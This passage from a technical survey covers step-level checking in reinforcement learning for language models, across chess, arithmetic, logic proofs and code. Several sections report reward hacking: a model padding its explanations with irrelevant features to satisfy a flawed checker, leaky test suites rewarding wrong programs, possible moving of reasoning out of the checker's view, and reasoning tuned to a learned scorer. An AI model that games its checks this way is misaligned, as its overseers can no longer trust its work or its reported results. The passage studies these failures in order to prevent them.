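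The model trained with step checks gave ratings that agreed with its own labels in 89.5% of cases, compared with 36% to 51% for three much larger untrained models. The study does not report this figure for the model trained on final ratings alone, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the step checks.

### Chess analysis and word problems

The medical guidelines supply a ready-made list of steps, but Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to create one in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. Their method, verifiable process supervision (VPS), first fine-tunes a model on synthetic examples in a fixed format, so that simple text patterns can extract the model's claims without another language model.

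In chess, the model analyses several candidate moves and picks one. It states whether each move captures a piece, gives check or forces mate, how play would probably continue, and how likely the player is to win. The program verifies the claims about captures and checks using the rules of the game, and compares the estimates with output from the chess engine Stockfish, computed before training. A win rate within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's gets full credit, and the credit falls to zero at an error of 10 points. If the engine's win rate is 82% and the model's estimate is 87%, the credit is about 0.5.

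Another check tests whether the final move is the one the model gave the highest win rate. VPS adds a weighted average of the check scores to the reward for the chosen move. During training, the weights shift towards the kinds of claim the model still gets wrong. Unlike the step checks, the reward for the move is learned, as it comes from a small neural network that estimates the move's chance of winning.

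| Training of Qwen3-8B | Best move chosen | Average win-rate error | Move agrees with own analysis | Distinct moves analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format examples only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% | 2.2 |
| Then reward for the move | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% | 1.6 |
| Then reward for the move and step checks | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% | 3.1 |

Training on the move alone improved the moves but worsened the analysis. Adding the step checks fixed the analysis and hardly changed which moves the model chose. The pattern was the same in a Llama-based model with eight billion parameters, where agreement fell to 31.2% without the step checks and reached 98.5% with them.

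The win-rate error counts a missing claim as an error of 100 points, so part of the decline may reflect omitted claims rather than false ones. When Kim and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on the move alone, its average error reached the maximum of 100 points, most likely because it had almost stopped stating win rates.

Another experiment used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the reasoning during training. GPT-4o rated the resulting model's analyses 2.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for VPS. The model trained with the judge tended to write in an informal, think-aloud style, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini wrongly scored this style as careful reasoning.

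The most direct test in mathematics applied the same method to GSM8K. The program checked whether each stated equation was true and whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning.

| Training of Qwen3-0.6B | Right answers | True equations | Answer matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format examples only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Then answer reward | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
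| Then answer reward and step checks | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

The share of false equations fell from about a third to less than a tenth, but accuracy barely changed. Apparently, the errors that the checks removed were rarely the reason for a wrong answer.

### Logic problems with machine-checked steps

Unlike an arithmetic evaluator, a logic checker can test whether a conclusion follows from what came before. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROOF-R1, a training method that uses such a checker. Each problem gives its premises both in English and in formal logic, so no language model has to translate them.

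In PROOF-R1, the model must state the earlier statements each step uses, the step's conclusion and the rule of inference. An SMT solver then tests whether the conclusion follows from those statements, as in FoVer. For example, suppose every manager and every engineer has access to a system, and Alex is an engineer but not a manager. If the model concludes that Alex lacks access because he is not a manager, the step fails because the conclusion does not follow. Any later step that cites this conclusion also fails.

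Each step receives a score:

- 0 if it is not in the required format
- 0.1 if it is in the right format but its conclusion does not follow
- 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the named rule does not justify it or the step makes no progress
- 1 if it passes every check.

Training compares this score with a running average for steps that use the same rule, because some rules are harder to apply than others. PROOF-R1 also traces the final answer back through the statements it depends on. Only steps on that path share in the reward for a right answer, so a true but irrelevant step gets none of it. However, a step that failed the solver's test can still be on the path and share in this reward despite its own low score, so PROOF-R1 does not enforce a strict floor either.

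Zhang and colleagues removed only the step checks from the method. The results below are for the hard part of ProverQA, a set of logic problems.

| Model and training | Right answers | Steps that follow logically | Steps that also pass the rule check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no step checks | 37.9% | 40.2% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, step checks | 44.9% | 58.7% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, no step checks | 90.3% | 82.5% | 57.7% |
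| Qwen3-8B, step checks | 92.6% | 93.6% | 90.2% |

The last two columns measure nearly what the training rewarded, so improvement there is unsurprising. Answer accuracy is a more independent test, and it rose by seven points for the weaker model and two for the stronger one. Unlike the equation checks on GSM8K, these checks test whether a step is justified, which may be why they also improved answer accuracy.

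Across all of ProverQA, PROOF-R1 beat the best competing method by 3.2 points in answer accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen3-8B, two systems that call the model many times per problem answered slightly more problems correctly, but PROOF-R1 had the largest share of valid steps. Training on ProverQA also raised answer accuracy on ProofWriter, another set of logic problems, from 80.9% to 94.9%.

### How training treats steps without a check

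Few steps in the logic format are untestable, but most tasks have many untestable steps. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) give an explicit rule for handling such steps in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*. Their system extracts whatever a program can test, such as an equation, a citation or a record of running code. It leaves steps without an applicable check out of the average. An applicable check scores zero if it fails or if its required evidence is missing. If the checker finds nothing to score, the whole solution gets no process reward.

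The choice of rule changes what the model is rewarded for writing. The table compares three rules on four-step solutions to the baker's problem, using an arithmetic checker and equal weights. Only the "left out" column follows the rule of Xu and colleagues.

| Solution | Untestable steps left out | Untestable steps pass | Untestable steps fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, with the multiplication in words and one true equation | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
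| Flawed in the same way, but with 6 × 8 = 42 as an equation | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Correct, entirely in words | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When untestable steps are left out of the score, putting the false multiplication in words doubles the flawed solution's score. The flawed solution also scores higher than a correct solution with no equations. Counting untestable steps as passes still rewards hiding the error, and counting them as failures gives the correct solution a score of zero.

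The final reward is w times the answer reward plus (1 − w) times the process reward. Training uses the answer reward alone for the first 50 updates, then draws w at random between 0 and 1 for each problem. With this method, Qwen3.5-4B reached 60.18% accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, compared with 57.73% with ordinary GRPO. The HotpotQA checks compare the model's evidence with its sources, so the result is weak evidence about the mathematics checker, which tests only numerical equations.

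VPS handles the problem more strictly. It does not score claims that do not apply, such as a forced mate in a position that has none, but it gives zero for a required claim that the model omits. This works because the format specifies which claims a complete analysis must contain. VPRMs also give no credit for a missing step.

### Steps written to suit the checker

A model can exploit a step checker without making any false statement, by adding material that always passes. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured this in models that explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request by citing which of the request's ten features decided the outcome. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can compute exactly which features are relevant to each decision.

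A four-billion-parameter model was trained against a flawed deterministic checker, which tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Adding features never causes a failure on this test, and the model learned to add them. The checker's score reached 0.940 out of 1, while the exact score, which penalises irrelevant features, fell from 0.731 to 0.667. By the end of the two runs, the model cited an average of 7.5 and 8.6 features, and in one published example it cited eight when three were enough. When the model was trained on the exact score instead, that score rose to 0.871.

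The original test used 96 held-out cases. The flawed checker also did harm in all ten repeat runs. The size of the effect varied, but it exceeded two standard errors in seven of the runs. The counterpart in mathematics would be a solution padded with true but useless equations.

There is less evidence on whether models move their real reasoning into text the checker can't check. Kim and colleagues come closest to testing this. They altered the win rates in a model's finished analysis so that the candidate moves ranked differently. The final move then changed in 93.6% of positions for the VPS model and 41.5% for the model trained without step checks. The claims that VPS checked therefore strongly influenced the answer, at least in chess. For GSM8K, they report the share of equations that were true, but not whether the number of equations changed or whether more of the work moved into words.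 Pronesti and colleagues did not test for either kind of evasion.

PROOF-R1 lets the model write a free-form analysis before the formal steps, and the step scores do not cover this analysis. A model could find the answer there and construct the proof afterwards. The proof would be just as valid but would not show how the model reached its answer. PROOF-R1's proofs were closer to the reference proofs in level of detail than those of the competing methods. This is some evidence against padding, but it does not show where the reasoning took place.

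### What carries over to free-form mathematics

All these methods depend on a fixed output format, and models do not always learn one on their own. In the chess experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without format examples never produced a valid answer. The checker also needs reference labels, an engine's output or formal premises to compare each claim with, and it must be able to test enough of the reasoning to matter.

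Ordinary mathematical solutions only partly meet these conditions. A problem can have many valid solutions, so a fixed list of expected steps like the one VPRMs use would reject correct but unexpected arguments. Equations are easy to extract, but the GSM8K result suggests that checking them makes the calculations more reliable without producing more right answers. That result comes from a very small model on grade-school problems, and checking equations may help even less with stronger models, which probably miscalculate less often.

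PROOF-R1's approach is closer to what checking mathematics requires, because it tests whether a step follows and whether the answer depends on it. But it requires formal premises, which a mathematics problem in ordinary language does not include. A language model would have to write them, and the translators that Gui and colleagues tested often corrected errors that a checker should catch.

Every step can be tested when the model writes formal mathematics from the start. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* describes training in which Lean checks each tactic, a single command in a formal proof. With two existing theorem-proving models, rewarding individual tactics as well as complete proofs worked better in most settings than rewarding complete proofs alone. However, the method can only train models to write Lean.

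## Evidence from code generation

Like a Lean proof, a program is already formal, so compilers, type checkers, static analysers and tests can check it exactly as the model wrote it, with no translation step to introduce errors. But a half-written program often cannot run, so most checks have to wait for the finished program, which makes them outcome checks. Wrong programs can also pass tests if they work on the inputs tried.

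### One bug and the checks that catch it

This short Python function should return the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(numbers: list[int]) -> int:
    best = 0
    for x in numbers:
        best = max(best, x)
    return best
```

For the list [−3, −1], the function returns 0 instead of −1. The second line should be `best = numbers[0]`. The table compares this bug with three others, each in an otherwise correct version of the function. A static analyser looks for likely defects without running the code.

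| Bug | Parser | Static analyser | Type checker | Tests on [3, 8, 5] and [4] | Test on [−3, −1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing colon | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Misspelt variable, `return bset` | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Text instead of a number, `return str(best)` | Missed | Usually missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Wrong starting value, `best = 0` | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

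Only a test with no positive numbers catches the last bug. Running that test earlier would not help. After two lines, the function returns nothing and fails every test, whether the second line is right or wrong. After three lines, it does not parse, because the loop has no body. A system that tested every unfinished version would reject the correct ones too.

### Training on a leaky test suite

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measures what happens in training when such tests are missing. The author preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and the criterion for success before collecting the data. The comparison had two arms, each with five training runs that used different random seeds. Every run used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on the same 250 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

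The two arms differed only in the tests that supplied the reward. The leaky arm used MBPP's own tests, about three per problem. The hardened arm replaced them with the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per problem. A program in the leaky arm counted as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The extra tests were also used to score both arms on 292 held-out problems.

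| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| False positives among all programs sampled in the leaky arm | 8.8% |
| False positives among rewarded programs in the leaky arm | About 15% |
| Audited false positives confirmed as wrong code | 47.6% |
| Lead of the leaky arm in training reward | 8.4 points |
| Lead of the hardened arm on held-out problems | 0.2 points |

The paper describes the 8.8% as a share of rewarded programs in one place and as a share of all programs in another, but only the second description fits its other figures.

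The audit covered all 2,821 false positives and confirmed 48% of them, with an uncertainty interval of 36% to 61%. Many of the others came from faults in the extra tests, and the confirmed share fell from 69% to 48% as the audit excluded more of these cases. For one problem, 48 of the 102 extra tests required wrong answers because the reference solution that generated them had a bug. The hardened arm therefore had false negatives too. At the 48% share, wrong code made up about 4% of all sampled programs, or 7% of the rewarded ones.

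The leaky arm's higher training reward did not reflect better programming. The leak also did no measurable harm on held-out problems, where the 95% upper bound on the hardened arm's lead was 0.75 points, half the preregistered margin of 1.5. But training improved either arm by only about two points on these problems, so the leak could have eliminated about a third of the possible gain undetected.

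False positives' share of rewarded programs barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last, even though GRPO rewarded only wrong code in 12% of the groups with at least one passing program. The untrained model already produced the characteristic wrong output for nine of the eleven most persistent leaks, which suggests that the tests selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones.

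This is likely because each leak rewards a particular mistake on a particular problem. Egashira and colleagues planted phrases that worked on every problem, so a model could learn one trick and reuse it. Starting from zero, by contrast, helps only in functions like `largest`.

Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, gave similar results, with 45% and 63% of false positives confirmed as wrong code. Doubling the training to 800 steps produced no growth in either, although the Llama runs could have missed a moderate increase. On held-out problems whose original tests leaked, the hardened arm did 1.6 points better with Qwen but 1.4 points worse with DeepSeek, so these problems show no consistent sign of damage either. All three models have at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote very short programs. Larger models on longer tasks may find more general exploits.

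Developers can find most of the leaks before training. The study drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted where false positives would occur in training (rank correlation 0.80). On problems flagged as leaky, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% elsewhere. Repairing the tests of 18 problems would have removed about half of the false positives. Ray's fuzzing, which also covered code verifiers, serves the same purpose with generated inputs. The problem also occurs outside MBPP. The paper cites an audit of two sets of software-engineering tasks in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

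A learned scorer might catch some of what the tests miss. In an exploratory part of the study, frontier models read programs by the small DeepSeek and Llama models without running them. GPT-5.6 separated confirmed false positives from correct programs with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.96, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 0.89. On its own programs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached only 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. A second frontier model did about as badly on those programs, which fits the earlier evidence that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. A learned judge is therefore probably most useful alongside a test suite when it is much stronger than the model being trained.

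### Rewards that do not run the program

Static checks are cheaper than tests and give a signal even when every program fails. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, compared them with tests as rewards for two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder. These models write code by repeatedly filling in a masked text instead of adding one word at a time. The five rewards all score the finished program:

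- Format: whether code can be extracted from the response.
- Syntax: whether the code parses.
- Static checking: the score that the analyser Pylint gives the code, divided by ten.
- Similarity: how closely the wording and structure match a reference solution.
- Tests: the share of tests passed.

The faulty `largest` would get full credit for format and syntax, and probably high scores for static checking and similarity. Pylint also penalizes poor style, so adding a missing description to the function could raise its score without fixing the bug.

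The table shows results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and LiveCodeBench, which contains harder competition problems. A problem counted as solved only if all three sampled programs passed every test.

| Reward in training | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9% | 14.9% | 69.1% | 3.6% |
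| Format | 65.2% | 14.0% | 68.3% | 8.1% |
| Syntax | 52.0% | 7.3% | 67.5% | 7.7% |
| Static checking | 67.1% | 15.5% | 70.9% | 4.0% |
| Similarity | 65.7% | 13.8% | 70.3% | 7.5% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is the most reliable reward that avoids running code. It beat the test-based reward by 13 points with DiffuCoder on HumanEval and made each round of sampling 9% faster. On MBPP, the two rewards scored within a point of each other for both models.

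The format reward does not depend on what the program does, yet it came within two points of static checking on HumanEval, a difference of about three problems. This casts doubt on the idea that training with Pylint made DiffuCoder better at writing correct code. Each result comes from a single seed, so the run with tests may instead have gone unusually badly. The comparison also gives no scores for the models before this training, so it is unclear which rewards improved them at all.

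The tests probably failed as a reward because most programs for the hard training problems did not pass them, which left GRPO with little to compare. When Ouyang and colleagues revealed the first half of the reference solution during training, the tests-only reward brought DiffuCoder to 68.9% on HumanEval, slightly above the score from static checking without hints.

Combining test rewards with static rewards did not reliably improve performance. Every mixture lowered DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score, from 14.9% to between 8.4% and 10.8%. All the mixtures helped Dream-Coder, which had done very badly with tests alone, and the one with all five rewards reached 11.1%. During training, the total reward rose mostly because the models quickly satisfied the format and syntax checks, while the test reward stayed low. Because the rewards were added together, a program that failed every test could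 still receive reward for its format and syntax.

### CodeTool: an execution check plus a learned score

A system can check code step by step if every step is a complete piece of code. *CodeTool* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that answer requests by calling online services. At each step, the model writes a short Python program that calls a service, and an interpreter runs it. The model sees the result before it writes the next step.

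CodeTool samples several candidates for each step and keeps the one with the highest total

R = R_spot + R_latent.

R_spot is 1 if the code runs successfully and 0 if it does not. R_latent is a PRM's estimate of how much the step helps to complete the task. The PRM learns this from sampled continuations, with the target

α^(1 − p) × β^(τ/L),

where p is the share of continuations that succeed, τ is their average number of steps, and α, β and L are constants. Because α and β are at most 1, the target lies between 0 and 1. It is higher for steps that often lead to success and lower for those that lead to long solutions.

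CodeTool adds the check's result to the learned score, so a crashing step cannot outscore a working one as long as the PRM's scores stay between 0 and 1. For example, if one candidate crashes with a learned score of 0.9 and another runs with a learned score of 0.3, the totals are 0.9 and 1.3, and CodeTool keeps the one that runs. If the learned score counted double, the totals would be 1.8 and 1.6, and the crashing step would score higher.

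CodeTool's sum therefore selects the same step as a veto whenever at least one candidate runs. If every candidate crashes, the sum selects the one the PRM scores highest, whereas a veto would reject them all and the system would have to sample again or stop.

Passing the check is only weak evidence that a step is correct, because incorrect code can run without error, as when a step calls the wrong service or `largest` is given a list of negative numbers. Only the PRM can reject such steps, so the check does not prevent the PRM's false positives on code that runs.

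Lu and colleagues tested CodeTool with several models, including three with seven billion parameters, on StableToolBench, a benchmark of requests that require online services. They used 580 of its 765 solvable tasks because some of the stored service responses were missing. The baselines included ToolLLaMA, a model trained on successful examples, and two systems trained by reinforcement learning. They report that CodeTool did better than existing methods on StableToolBench and on a set of film-database requests. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer solved the task, so the measure of success also depends on a learned model.

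### Posterior-GRPO: learned credit only for programs that pass

In training, a sum no longer works like a veto, even if no failing program can outscore a passing one. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, give a learned reward for good reasoning only if the finished program passes all its tests. Their reward is

R = R_format + R_tests + R_tests × R_reasoning.

R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout, and R_tests is 1 if the program passes every test. R_reasoning is a reward model's score, between 0 and 1, for the reasoning written before the code. If the program fails any test, R_tests is 0 and the reasoning gets no reward. This is a strict guard against false positives, but it applies only to whole programs, because neither the tests nor the reward model checks individual steps.

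A larger language model created the reward model's training data by writing reasoning for each problem, then an improved and a degraded version of that reasoning. The reward model learned to prefer the better version in each pair.

The revised paper, *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares this rule with two weaker ones. Direct addition always adds the reasoning score, and a soft gate multiplies it by the share of tests passed. The table applies all three rules to versions of `largest`, using the tests on [3, 8, 5], [4] and [−3, −1]. The reasoning scores are invented, and the table omits the format reward because it is the same for every row.

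| Version | Reasoning score | Direct addition | Soft gate | Hard gate | Hard gate without the third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Starts from zero | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Misspelt variable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the tests are complete, the correct version scores highest under all three rules. Direct addition causes trouble when every sampled program fails. As with HERO, the learned score then determines the whole update, and the model learns to write whatever reasoning the reward model scores highly. With the hard gate, all the failing programs get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group.

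The experiment fits this account. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for 500 steps under each rule. With direct addition, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. With the hard gate, the reasoning score rose slowly and performance improved with it. The soft gate did better than direct addition but worse than the hard gate.

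The main results compare the full method with GRPO trained only on test and format rewards. BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The average also includes the original HumanEval and MBPP.

| Benchmark | Before training | Without the reasoning reward | Posterior-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| MBPP+ | 71.7% | 75.1% | 76.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 56.1% | 58.5% | 68.3% |
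| LiveCodeBench, medium | 3.8% | 15.1% | 20.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6.9% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| BigCodeBench, full | 41.0% | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 18.2% | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Average of nine scores | 50.4% | 54.9% | 57.4% |

The reasoning reward raised the average by 2.5 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 4.5%. About two thirds of the gain came from the easy and medium parts of LiveCodeBench, which are small. The published percentages fit 166 LiveCodeBench problems in total, of which the model solved 46 with the reasoning reward and 39 without it.

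Other experiments also found improvements but were just as small. With Qwen3-4B, the LiveCodeBench score rose from 32.5% to 36.1%, a gain of six problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.0% to 51.5%, although the MATH-500 score stayed at 83.0% and the gain on AIME was two problems.

Fan and colleagues also tried a finer outcome reward, which gives 1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. After 400 training steps, the score on LiveCodeBench was 24.1% with this reward alone, 25.3% with their own method and 27.1% with both. These scores correspond to 40, 42 and 45 solved problems, so only a few problems support the suggestion that the two signals complement each other.

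The reward model helped even though it was not very accurate. On a benchmark of 219 pairs, it scored the better reasoning higher in 62.6% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Each pair contains sound reasoning behind a correct program and flawed reasoning behind a wrong one. Under the hard gate, however, the model's scores count only for programs that have passed, and the benchmark does not measure how well the model ranks the reasoning behind those programs.

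When every program in a group passes, the reasoning scores determine the whole update. Fan and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the policy learns nothing from such groups under ordinary GRPO. But it also gives the reward model the most influence on problems that the policy already solves.

The floor also depends on the quality of the tests. In the last column of the `largest` table, the test on negative numbers is missing, and the version that starts from zero gets a higher reward than the correct one. The learned reward can therefore worsen the effect of an incomplete test suite by favouring wrong programs with persuasive reasoning.

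### Checks on individual lines

Changing one line of a complete program and running the result also avoids the problem of half-written programs. Fan and colleagues describe PRLCoder as a PRM that scores single lines, with labels from compiling and testing altered and rewritten programs. For example, if `best = 0` replaces the correct line in `largest`, a test on negative numbers will fail, and the new line will be labeled wrong. Without that test, the line would be labeled correct, and the PRM would learn from the false label.

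SecCodePRM labels steps with the help of static analysis, so it can learn from code that no one has run. In both systems, as in FoVer and LeanPRM, the deterministic tool only supplies training labels and cannot override the PRM's later outputs.

*BoT-GRPO* (2026) uses such tools during reinforcement learning. Its main task is writing small web applications with React, a JavaScript library. The method penalises lines flagged by the compiler or by ESLint, a static analyser for JavaScript, and gives the surrounding text smaller penalties. The tools check the finished program, but the penalties indicate which part the model should change. A language-model judge also assigns line penalties. The GRPO baseline has neither kind of penalty, so comparing it with BoT-GRPO cannot show how much the deterministic checks contribute.

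ExecVerify comes closest to a deterministic check of reasoning steps. It rewards a model for correctly predicting the intermediate states of a program, such as the value of a variable after a certain line. When `largest` runs on [−3, −1], `best` is 0 after the first pass through the loop. A model that assumes the function works as intended would predict −3 and receive no reward. The interpreter supplies the exact value, so the check needs no translation. However, the check tests only whether the model understands what a program does, so a correct prediction about a faulty program earns the same reward as one about a correct program.
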